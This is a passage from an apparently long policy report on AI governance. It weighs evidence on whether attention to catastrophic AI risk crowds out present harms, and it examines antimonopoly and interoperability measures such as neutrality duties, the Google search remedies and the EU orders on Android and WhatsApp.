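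One result did point toward distraction. In the second study, the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though this just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The larger third study found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Given the margin of error implied by its p-value, the effect could range from about −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a drop as large as the earlier one looks unlikely.

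Participants read five headlines once, which is far less exposure than years of news, and answered immediately. They could also give every harm a high score, whereas a committee chair has to decide which bill to hear first. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks from treating AI as human, accepts the result for individuals but considers the question open for funding and regulatory attention. Still, the critics' claim about public worry is probably wrong, or the effect is too small to matter much.

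### Press coverage

The press reports more AI harms than it used to. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, maintains a database of AI incidents reported in the media. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) charts the monthly count from January 2020 to August 2026 and finds an overall rise. The recorded harms include damage to people's rights, physical safety and finances. According to *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), an OECD paper found growing coverage of synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and fraud, and job disruption.

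But more people use AI every year, so more goes wrong and reporters have more to write about. The number of stories about welfare algorithms could double while their share of AI coverage halved. The OECD's count would not show this, or what an editor left out to make room for a story about extinction.

By 2026, stories about present harms and stories about catastrophic risk were also harder to tell apart. When an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, the company suffers a present harm, and safety advocates see a warning of something worse. The incident count does not support the idea that catastrophe has driven present harms out of the news, though they might still have received more prominent coverage without it.

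### Research and funding

Safety and ethics researchers do mostly write papers with others in their own camp. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched about 102,000 papers from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and selected 6,442 on safety or ethics. They classified the papers by keyword and traced who had written with whom. In 83.1 percent of collaborations, both authors belonged to the same camp.

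The split is less complete than that figure suggests. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had used keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the camps depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest co-author chains linking the camps. But the figure was still 53 percent when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, so most of this dependence seems to come from a few prolific people writing with many others, as happens in any field.

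None of this shows that safety research displaced ethics research. Two groups of researchers can both grow while ignoring each other, and the paper counts here were almost equal, with 2,874 on safety alone and 2,959 on ethics alone.

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) counted papers at leading AI conferences by topic. Papers on AI safety, broadly defined, rose from about 600 in 2022 to more than 2,000 in 2025. False information and discrimination remained the most common topics. Malicious uses, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, came third with far fewer papers. Only 10 of 18,000 papers in 2025 studied whether chatbots are addictive or erode people's skills. Chalkidis and Søgaard attribute this gap to companies' incentives and to the difficulty of measuring such harms. They did not count research on loss of control, so they cannot rule out that it drew people away from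 other work.

Critics still make the claim about money. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that fear of extinction diverts funding and policy attention. Swoboda and colleagues answer with a 2023 review by Grunewald, which found that searches for AI ethics and related harms had grown or held steady and that ethics organizations were still raising money. For example, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, roughly quadrupling the annual amount. But grants take months to arrange, so 2023 was too early to see the full effect of that spring's alarm about extinction.

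Later pledges also suggest that attention to catastrophe has not crowded out funding for present harms. Ten American foundations promised more than $200 million in November 2023 for work on AI's present harms and public benefits, and in October 2025 a group of ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced $500 million over five years for a similar purpose. The two fields also depend on largely different donors. Much of the money for research on catastrophic risk has come from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which probably would not have spent it on union organizing instead.

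Public spending is a better place to look for crowding out, because ministries share one budget. In 2023 the British government committed £100 million to the task force that became its AI Safety Institute. Some of that money might otherwise have gone to the regulators who handle privacy or discrimination, but it might equally have gone to something unrelated, such as roads. Overall, the figures for papers and private grants show no sign of displacement, and the effect on government budgets is unknown.

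### Laws and legislative time

American states pass many more laws about present harms than about catastrophe. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from the legislative tracking firm MultiState, counted 144 AI laws enacted in 2025. Of these, 67 covered deepfakes, and only California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act dealt with frontier safety. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted another 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026. Fourteen covered companion chatbots, and at least six restricted health insurers' use of AI. At that point, only Illinois was about to add a full frontier law, and Connecticut had protected whistleblowers at frontier labs by law.

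Counting laws is a crude way to measure how much time legislators spend on an issue, since a deepfake bill may pass in an afternoon while SB 1047 occupied California's legislators for much of 2024. Swoboda and colleagues cite Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 as evidence that politicians were not preoccupied with the future, but legislators had already spent that time on the bill. The fact that Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content the same year is more relevant.

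Brennen does report one serious loss for the critics, a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado, which had passed the leading law of this kind in 2024, cut it back severely. Federal pressure probably did more than any warning about extinction to decide which present harms states dealt with. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws that he considered burdensome, and his order singled out Colorado's. The order spared laws on child safety and data centers, and states went on to pass many laws on both.

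States' own studies of AI also contain little about catastrophe. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared all 18 reports that state AI committees had published with research papers on AI risk. The table gives the share of reports and the share of papers that mentioned each risk.

| Risk | Research papers | State committee reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
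| Greater inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits | 41% | 16% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | 48% | 0% |

Sixteen percent of 18 reports is about three, so small differences mean little. But attention to rogue AI clearly did not lead the committees to neglect discrimination. They did neglect concentrated power, which critics say talk of catastrophe pushes aside, but such talk can hardly be the cause here because the reports barely mentioned catastrophe.

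African governments show much the same pattern. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) examines 35 speeches and official statements from 2023 to 2026, along with national strategies. Officials talked mostly about development. When they discussed safety, they focused overwhelmingly on near-term concerns and gave less attention to longer-term problems such as the concentration of AI power.

Attention to catastrophe has not crowded out present harms in state lawmaking, judging by the number of laws, and probably has not in the subjects that state officials study. It may still have done so in particular legislatures at particular times, such as California's in 2024.

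### Access to officials

The critics have their best evidence here, because invitations are limited. The Bletchley summit had room for only 100 people, which its organizers attributed to the size of the venue, according to Verdict, a business news site. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. Civil society groups and others ran a parallel series of events, the AI Fringe, for people and subjects outside the official agenda, but this did not include them in the ministers' discussions.

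The British government justified its choice by saying that existing international processes and national governments could handle present harms better, and a summit does suit worldwide dangers more than local ones. But this explains the agenda better than the guest list, because a union official can have useful views on whether companies should test their own products, even when the tests concern biological weapons.

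It is less clear that fear of catastrophe gave companies their privileged access. Migineishvili and colleagues report that New Jersey's AI committee wrote that it wanted to include underserved communities, yet 19 of its 35 outside participants came from industry and only three from civic groups. The committee's report did not discuss AI pursuing its own goals. Kentucky's committee heard from Microsoft and Google. Companies seem to make up most of the participants whatever the subject, so a meeting about discrimination would not necessarily have included more union members.

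The remits of government safety institutes are another test of whether catastrophe crowds out present harms. Britain's institute at first studied AI's effects on society as well as its dangerous capabilities. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This may not be evidence of crowding out, because ministers were moving toward national security and crime, and they also gave the institute a team on criminal misuse, including AI-made images of child sexual abuse. A few months later the American government removed "safety" from its own institute's name. By then governments had also become less interested in extinction. The Paris summit in February 2025 put the future of work and public-interest AI on its main agenda.

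For access, then, the critics were right about Bletchley. They have a weaker case that talk of catastrophe keeps them out in general.

### Campaigns that combined the two

Both camps have won more when they had a common opponent. The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Republicans in Congress proposed in 2025 threatened both Colorado's discrimination law and California's safety bills. The AFL-CIO and the Future of Life Institute both opposed it, and neither had to accept the other's view of the danger. The Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1. Many state officials and child-safety groups also objected, so the two camps cannot take sole credit.

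A similar mix of groups opposed OpenAI's plan to free its business from its nonprofit parent's control. Former employees and AI researchers feared that the company would drop its legal duty to put humanity before profit. California charities and labor groups wanted the state to protect the nonprofit's charitable assets. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the power to challenge the plan. The campaigners probably made it easier for the attorneys general to take a firm position.

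A case for such alliances already existed. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's present effects on politics and society can make other existential risks worse. For example, a country whose citizens no longer trust evidence would find it harder to respond to a pandemic. If this is right, some work on present harms also reduces the risk of catastrophe.

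But groups with different priorities can block a proposal more easily than they can write one. The AFL-CIO and the Future of Life Institute could oppose the moratorium together without deciding whether a new regulator should first investigate hiring software or test AI models for bioweapons risks.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, went further and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders is the first prominent American politician to demand one.

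*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition is very broad, since it would ban a system that merely matched people. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said might already count as artificial general intelligence.

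The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had set rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty." The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, but it had support from employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

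In 2023, many progressives saw warnings of extinction as a sales pitch and wanted politicians to ignore them. Sanders draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that if executives admit they are losing control of their technology, the government should stop them from building it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the aim as stopping "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control." *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026), a report by the progressive news site Common Dreams, opens with a quotation warning against letting "a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules." This is the argument about regulatory capture, which the sponsors now use to support a catastrophic-risk law.

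Events probably explain part of the change. Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026), in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*, link the proposal to a string of AI-powered cyberattacks. They also quote Casar's earlier call for Democrats to become "AI populists" who side with working people against billionaires. A ban on superintelligence fits that politics well because billionaires are building the technology.

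Sanders was still addressing present harms in the months before his September bill. In March he proposed a moratorium on new data centers. The findings in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) begin with experts' warnings of catastrophe, but according to Gizmodo, Congress could have lifted the moratorium only by passing laws that prevented job losses and higher electricity prices and required government review of AI systems before release. In June he proposed giving the public half of the largest AI companies, and *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, cites threats to jobs, privacy and mental health. The September bill, which made him the face of the issue, was about catastrophe, and a skeptic could still point out that its summary mentions none of these harms.

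Not every progressive has moved as far. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out AlgorithmWatch's position that long-term risks should be taken seriously but that extreme predictions, whether hopeful or gloomy, hinder good regulation. The bill is better evidence about leading politicians than about the researchers who began the dispute in 2023.

It also conflicts with progressives' concerns about market power, because federal approval could entrench established companies once the pause ends. Sanders and Casar may accept that risk to gain control over the companies, but they can no longer treat licensing as an idea that only Sam Altman would support.

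## What would antimonopoly regulation of AI require?

The agency that Sanders and Casar want to create could decide who may build advanced AI and still leave the same few companies in charge. Antimonopoly critics would rather change the industry's structure by limiting which businesses one company can own and requiring it to serve its rivals fairly. Most of their tools are more than a century old, but no American law yet applies them to the AI industry as a whole.

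This approach is also called neo-Brandeisian, after Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court justice who thought very large companies endangered democracy as well as their customers. Lina Khan helped revive his ideas in a 2017 article on Amazon, where she argued that a company can keep prices low while gaining dangerous power over other businesses.

Since the late 1970s, American courts have used a narrower test, the consumer-welfare standard. Under it, a company breaks antitrust law only if it weakens competition in a way that hurts consumers, for example through higher prices, poorer quality or less innovation, and harming a competitor alone is not enough. Barnett (2026) relies on this standard in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* to argue against early antitrust action in AI.

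### One partnership under two standards

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI looks good under the consumer-welfare standard. Barnett argues that without Microsoft's money and data centers, OpenAI might still be an obscure start-up. In December 2025, ChatGPT had about 75 percent of the American chatbot market, against 9 percent for Microsoft's own Copilot. OpenAI had also licensed its chatbot to Apple and was undercutting Microsoft's prices for business customers. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, and in October 2025 it gave up its right of first refusal to provide OpenAI's cloud services. So consumers got a popular product sooner, and Barnett sees no sign that Microsoft shut out a rival.

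A neo-Brandeisian would begin with OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft, which was at once its investor, its supplier of computing power, a seller of its models and a competitor in chatbots. Those roles create a conflict of interest even if prices fall. The conflict may also have affected OpenAI's 2025 agreement to buy Windsurf, which makes an AI programming tool, for $3 billion. According to *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan 2026), the purchase fell through partly because Windsurf worried about how OpenAI's contract with Microsoft would affect its product. No consumer paid more because the deal failed, so a consumer-welfare analysis could easily overlook it.

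Barnett's best evidence comes from 2025, after the contract had loosened. By then, OpenAI had been tied to Microsoft's cloud for more than five years. But the neo-Brandeisian view does not easily explain how OpenAI would otherwise have raised the money when it had little revenue.

### A different tool for each layer

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, propose governing AI with the law that the United States developed for railroads, telephones and banks. They would write rules in advance rather than rely on antitrust suits, which take years, deal with one company at a time, and have become harder to win over the past four decades. They think advance rules are possible because the industry's basic layers change slowly even when its products change fast.

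| Layer | Their diagnosis | Their main tools |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia leads in design, TSMC in manufacturing, and only ASML makes the machines for the smallest chips | Subsidies that help new firms; a duty to serve customers equally while chips are scarce |
| Cloud | Three firms dominate, and they compete with their own customers | Structural separation; a neutrality duty; easier switching; a public cloud |
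| Models | High costs and control of data favor a few developers | A neutrality duty for developers that sell access; shared data; cooperatives |
| Applications | Many firms, which depend on the layers below | Mostly indirect, through fair access to models and computing |

The case for setting rules in advance is stronger for cloud computing, where the same three companies have led for years, than for AI models, where the leading company has changed several times since the paper was written.

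Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open-weight models will solve the problem, because these models still need chips and data centers. A cloud company can also profit from other people's open software. In 2019, for example, Amazon began selling a cloud database service based on the open-source database MongoDB.

Their most unusual suggestion is the cooperative, a company that its users own. American states tried something similar in the early nineteenth century, when they gave turnpike, canal and bank companies monopolies but limited shareholders' voting rights so that customers who held shares had more control. In AI, people might earn a stake in a model by contributing data. A cooperative would have little reason to overcharge its members, but it would still have to fund a frontier training run.

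### What would Google have to do?

Google runs a cloud business, develops Gemini, and holds a stake in Anthropic, so these tools would affect it more than almost any other company.

Structural separation would force Google to sell part of its business. Narechania and Sitaraman would separate the cloud from all the layers above it. They base this on the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred railroads from carrying most goods in which they had an interest. Taken literally, the proposal would require Google to give up Gemini and applications such as Gmail if it kept its cloud business. Google would almost certainly sell the cloud business instead. Lawmakers would then have to decide whether it could keep data centers for its own use.

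Antimonopoly regulation of AI would also have to define ownership. In 1909 the Supreme Court decided that under the Hepburn Act a railroad could still carry coal from a mining company in which it merely held shares. An AI law with the same gap would let Google keep both its cloud business and its stake in Anthropic, as long as it sold Gemini.

Under a neutrality duty, Google could keep all its businesses, but it would have to offer computing power to any lawful customer at published prices, and it could no longer give Gemini a discount or a better place in the queue. Google could still raise a rival's costs by raising prices for everyone. Suppose that it charges $2 an hour for a chip, and that Gemini and a rival lab each use 50 million hours a year. If Google doubles the price, each pays another $100 million, but Gemini's payment stays within Google. The rival's only protection is to move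 to another cloud, which may be slow or no cheaper. Regulators have sometimes dealt with this problem by setting prices themselves. Here, they would have to estimate Google's costs and a fair profit on equipment that soon goes out of date.

Narechania and Sitaraman think separation is easier to enforce than neutrality, since a regulator only has to check whether a company owns a forbidden business. Favoritism is harder to detect. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that the FTC, in its study of AI partnerships, found that a large cloud company had given a start-up lower priority for scarce chips to supply a developer it had partnered with. Such a start-up may never find out, or may be afraid to complain about a supplier it needs. But a separate cloud company could still favor some customers over others, so Narechania and Sitaraman would often use both tools.

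A public cloud would require nothing of Google, but it would give some of its customers an alternative.

### The AI neutrality proposal

Ramzanali and Rajan's proposal, published by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator in January 2026, would apply a neutrality duty to companies that sell access to AI models. Their main example is again Windsurf, which relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude. In mid-2025, less than a month after the press reported that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose direct access to several Claude models. Anthropic said it was saving capacity for lasting partnerships. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan added, "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." Anthropic also had a competing product, Claude Code. Some frustrated users left Windsurf.

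The draft law bans "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers. This covers price, speed, reliability and access to new versions, and it applies when a developer favors its own applications or a company it has invested in. OpenAI's start-up fund, for example, has invested in Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, so OpenAI has a reason to give Harvey better service than its competitors. The draft also bans several specific practices:

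- Offering a bundle that combines access to a model with a product not needed to provide that model.
- Favoring affiliated companies when computing power is scarce.
- Charging customers for switching models or using several at once.
- Using an application company's confidential business data to compete with it.

Developers would have to publish their prices, their policies on quality of service and their reasons for refusing customers. They could still sell faster service at a higher price, as long as the terms were fair. They could refuse companies that are under US sanctions or controlled by foreign adversaries. Ramzanali and Rajan also want an exception for fraud and security risks, but their sample text, read literally, says only that developers don't have to protect against malicious activity. It was presumably meant to say that they may. Congress would need to fix this, or a lab that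 cut off a suspected hacker might have to defend the decision in court.

The draft sets no minimum size, so a small developer would have the same duties as OpenAI, even though the proposal is meant to help small companies. It also defines a foundation model so broadly that the term could include a spam filter. Publishing prices would cost a small developer little, but defending lawsuits from disappointed customers would be expensive. The Open Markets Institute avoids burdening small developers by directing its similar demands at six named companies, though such a list needs regular updating.

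The law also might not have protected Windsurf. Ramzanali and Rajan say that Anthropic could not have cut it off, but Anthropic could reply that a company about to belong to its chief rival is not "similarly situated" to an independent one. A court would have to settle this, and probably could not do so in the five days Windsurf had.

Ramzanali and Rajan leave open who would enforce the rules. Congress could give the job to the FTC, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) or a new agency, and could also let states and injured companies sue.

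### What a court has already ordered

The most concrete American restrictions on how a large company distributes generative AI come from a case about search engines. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), issued in December, bars Google from requiring phone manufacturers to take Gemini to get its app store, and from paying them to leave out rival AI products. Google can pay to be the default, but only under contracts of a year or less. Qualified competitors can buy some of Google's search data at marginal cost and use it in their own AI products, but Google doesn't have to share its algorithms or finished language models.

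The court refused the structural remedies enforcers sought, including the sale of Google's Chrome browser. Enforcers had earlier wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies too, but they dropped that demand in March 2025. Mehta feared that selling Chrome would cause "substantial product degradation and a loss of consumer welfare," iClarified reports. He also expected competition from generative AI to weaken Google's hold on search.

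Ramzanali and Joel Thayer, who filed a brief in the appeal, think he had this backward. They argue in ProMarket that profits and data from the illegal monopoly helped pay for Google's AI, and that Google can now use its other products to promote Gemini. Google still pays Apple roughly $20 billion a year for default placement in its browser, and in January 2026 the two companies announced that Gemini would power Apple's assistant, Siri. Ramzanali and Thayer see this as the same tactic in a new market. But the press had reported before the announcement that Apple would pay Google for Gemini, in which case Google was selling Apple a product rather than paying for default placement.

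The Open Markets Institute opposes any payments for search defaults. It argues in *Open Markets Urges Appeals Court to Restore Competition in Search* that Google can always outbid smaller rivals, so allowing the payments preserves the system that the court found illegal. Federal and state enforcers also want the appeals court to stop Google from sharing search revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the whole verdict overturned. The two sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

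In August 2026, Google said that Gemini had a billion monthly users, five days after OpenAI announced the same for ChatGPT. This fits both Mehta's expectation of strong competition in AI and his critics' fear that Google can catch up in any new market by putting its product in front of people who already use its other products.

### Three objections

Barnett compares early antitrust action to the "PreCrime" police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people for crimes they haven't committed yet. He points out that leading technology companies often lose their position quickly. A regulator acting in early 2009 would have worried about Nokia, whose operating system had 37 percent of the mobile market. Five years later its share was 4 percent, after Google gave Android away to phone makers.

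Narechania and Sitaraman reply that waiting does harm too. The search case took more than five years to get from complaint to final judgment, and by then Google had dominated search for about two decades. They too cite Android, but to make the opposite point, since it left the world with two major mobile operating systems, Google's and Apple's. Barnett's history is good evidence that leaders can lose their place, but not that the market will be competitive afterward. Safety advocates also want to act before the harm is clear, so a critic who accepts the case for acting early on market power needs a different reason to reject it for catastrophic risk.

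Barnett's next objection is that integration often saves money. Suppose people buy 100 − P units of an AI service at a price of P dollars, and the computing power costs $20 per unit. A monopoly that owns both the cloud and the model charges $60 and sells 40 units. If the government splits it into two monopolies, each adds its own markup. The cloud company charges the model developer $60 and the developer charges customers $80, so customers pay more and buy only 20 units.

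The example assumes that only one developer exists after the split. If several compete, they can't add much to the $60 they pay for computing, so customers pay about as much as before. Separation is therefore safest where the layer above is competitive. Narechania and Sitaraman expect separation to help make that layer competitive, because a cloud company without its own model has no reason to hold other developers back. They also accept that regulators might keep chips and cloud computing together if the two work better that way. Barnett accepts that an integrated company can harm competition by withholding something that an equally or more efficient rival needs, but he doesn't think this has happened in AI.

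The most serious objection is about capital. A new frontier developer needs billions of dollars before it has much revenue, and Barnett doubts that ordinary venture capitalists would take the risk. In 2024, established companies took part in 23 percent of American venture investment, and in a larger share of AI investment. If cloud companies could not invest, he argues, they might be the only firms able to build frontier models.

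That was probably true of OpenAI in 2019, but it became less true within a few years. By Barnett's own figures, Microsoft was the only investor in OpenAI's $10 billion round of 2023, while the $6.6 billion round of 2024 had 15 investors. The leading labs now also have large revenues. A start-up challenging them has neither advantage, so a ban on cloud investment could protect OpenAI and Anthropic from new competitors. The neutrality proposal reduces this danger by allowing the investment but banning the favoritism. Cloud companies might then invest less, since preferential treatment is part of what they are paying for, but developers could still take their money.

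### Which tools need a new law?

| Tool | Can American authorities use it now? | Where they have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Separating cloud and models across the industry | No, Congress would have to act | Railroads, from 1906 |
| Breaking up one company | Yes, if it breaks antitrust law | AT&T in 1984; courts refused it for Google in 2025 and 2026 |
| Neutrality for all model developers | Perhaps, through an FTC rule | Telephones and broadband |
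| Setting cloud prices | No, Congress would have to act | Railroads and electricity, among others |
| Limits on one company's contracts | Yes, if it breaks antitrust law | Google search, now on appeal |

In September 2026, Google avoided a court-ordered breakup for the second time, in a separate case about online advertising, according to AppleInsider's *Google dodges breakup in DOJ ad monopoly case* (2026). The judge ordered Google to open up its advertising technology instead. Judges evidently prefer regulating a monopolist's conduct to breaking it up, even after it has lost in court, so anyone who wants to separate cloud companies from model developers probably has to persuade Congress.

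Ramzanali and Rajan also prefer a statute for neutrality because they expect companies to challenge an FTC rule in court. The history of net neutrality suggests that they are right to worry. The FCC adopted net neutrality rules for internet providers in 2015, repealed them under the first Trump administration and restored them in 2024, and a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025. California's 2018 net neutrality law survived an industry challenge. A state could pass a similar law for AI models, unless Congress overrides state AI laws first.

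## Could interoperability and portability weaken the large firms' hold?

A neutrality duty would make OpenAI and Google sell access to their models on fair terms. It would not help someone whose last two years of conversations are stored in ChatGPT, or a start-up whose assistant can't respond to a voice command on a locked Android phone. Portability, which lets users move data, history or settings from one provider to another, addresses the first problem, and interoperability, which lets products from different firms work together, addresses the second. Both can weaken a large firm's hold on its customers, but they do little about chips and data centers, and the companies best placed to use the new access are often large themselves.

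### Four things a rule could open

| | What the user or rival gets | Technical interface | What stays locked in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat history and memory | Past conversations and saved facts | A downloaded file, or a summary pasted into the new assistant | What the old assistant inferred, and its links to other apps |
| A business's customized model | Training examples, instructions and test questions | File download | The altered model, unless it is open-weight |
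| An agent's access to other firms' services | The ability to search, book or buy for a user | A programming interface, or an ordinary web page | Anything the service declines to offer |
| An assistant's access to a phone | Voice activation, screen contents, control of apps | Functions built into the operating system | Default settings and preinstalled apps |

Chat history is the easiest to move. ChatGPT users can download their conversations, and Claude can import a summary that a user copies from another assistant. Under Europe's GDPR, people have a right to receive their personal data in a machine-readable format and, where technically feasible, to have the company send it directly to a competitor. The right covers data that a person provided, and regulators read it as excluding what a company has inferred. A user who told her assistant that she has two children can take that information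 with her, but she may not be able to take an inference drawn from her questions, such as that she is short of money. California's privacy law also entitles consumers to a portable copy of their personal information.

A customized model is harder to move. Suppose a law firm pays a closed lab to fine-tune a model on 5,000 contracts that its lawyers have corrected. The firm can take the contracts elsewhere, but the altered weights stay on the lab's computers, and the changes would not fit another company's model anyway. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes cloud companies help customers switch and bans switching charges from January 2027. But providers can hold back their own trade secrets and intellectual property, which probably include the weights. Models go out of date quickly, however, which limits this lock-in. The firm will soon have to repeat the fine-tuning,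 and it can change suppliers then at little extra cost.

Access to services and phones differs from both because the company has to keep providing it. A company can slow down, change or close an interface after opening it, whereas it cannot easily take back a file it has handed over.

### What the open protocols do

Developers already have common technical standards for connecting agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, connects a model to outside tools. A retailer, for example, runs a small program called a server, which sends the assistant a list of tools, such as "search products," and the information each one needs. The model picks a tool, the assistant's software sends the request, and the server returns the result. With a shared standard, each company builds its side once. Ten assistants and ten retailers might otherwise need 100 separate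 connections. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets agents work with each other. Each agent publishes a "card" that describes what it can do and how to log in, and another agent can then send it a task.

Google gave its A2A protocol to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects, in June 2025. That December, Anthropic gave its own protocol, MCP, to a new fund it set up within the foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Large technology companies supply much of the money and could steer the protocols toward their own products, but they can't forbid rivals from using the protocols.

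Companies can still keep a rival out. A retailer can decline to run an MCP server, or run one that accepts requests only from approved assistants. It can let agents search but not pay, or limit them to a few requests a minute. All of this complies with the protocol, which specifies how two programs communicate once their owners have agreed to connect them. The disputes so far have been about whether a company has to allow the connection.

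### Android

Rival assistants already run on Android phones, but only Gemini can use many of the most useful functions. On July 16, 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to open 11 features to competitors for free under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets rules in advance for the largest platforms. According to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, users will be able to start a rival assistant by voice even when the screen is off. With their consent, the assistant will be able to read the screen, use data that apps store on the phone, and operate apps in a hidden window. It will also be able to use Google's small on-device models on the same terms as Google's own services.

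Google must do most of this by August 1, 2027, and has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. If it adds an ability to one of the 11 features, it must make that ability available to rivals at the same time as Gemini.

The phone matters because people generally carry only one. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels economics think tank, argues that anyone who wants to serve those users needs access to that device. But the decision gives rivals equal abilities without equal prominence, because phone makers may still preinstall an assistant, make it the default and charge for that placement. A small developer is likely to be outbid.

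Apple, which has its own operating system to protect, objected to the draft measures, partly on the grounds that the Commission wanted to open Android for uses that Google does not pursue with its own services. If courts agree that the law does not cover such uses, rivals will be able to match what Gemini does on Android phones but not to add functions that Google does not offer.

A second decision requires Google to start sharing anonymized search data in January 2027, and chatbots that offer search can qualify to receive it, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that Google has appealed both decisions to the EU's General Court, arguing that they would weaken privacy and create security risks. Google also says that Android is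 already open, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). An appeal does not by itself suspend either decision.

### WhatsApp

Companies can connect their own systems to WhatsApp through a business interface, and until October 2025 general-purpose AI assistants could use it to chat with people there. Meta then changed its terms to bar AI providers whose main offering was AI, "as determined by Meta in its sole discretion," according to the wording examined in the Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025) proceedings. New providers lost access immediately and existing assistants had until January 15, 2026, while Meta's own assistant remained on WhatsApp.

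The Italian authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms on December 24, 2025. Meta replied that chatbots had strained systems "not designed to support" them, according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025). That may be true, but the ban did not closely match the strain a bot caused. A bank's AI customer-service bot could send just as many messages and still be allowed, because the bank's main business was not AI.

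In March 2026 Meta readmitted rivals to WhatsApp for a fee. The European Commission judged that the fee had the same practical effect as the ban, and on June 9 it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. This was only the second time it had used its emergency power under its current antitrust rules, according to the Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, and Meta could be fined up to 10 percent of its annual revenue for ignoring it. In the full decision, published in October, the Commission also rejected Meta's argument that rivals did not need WhatsApp, MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports. The Commission has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law.

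Meta said it would appeal, and complained that "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" would get for free what European businesses pay for (Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Opening WhatsApp to ChatGPT weakens Meta's hold on its users and may indeed strengthen OpenAI's. But start-ups get the same access, and they have fewer other ways to reach people.

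### Amazon and Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet whose assistant can shop for users. When a user asks for an item on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, according to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Amazon told Perplexity to stop, then sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling.

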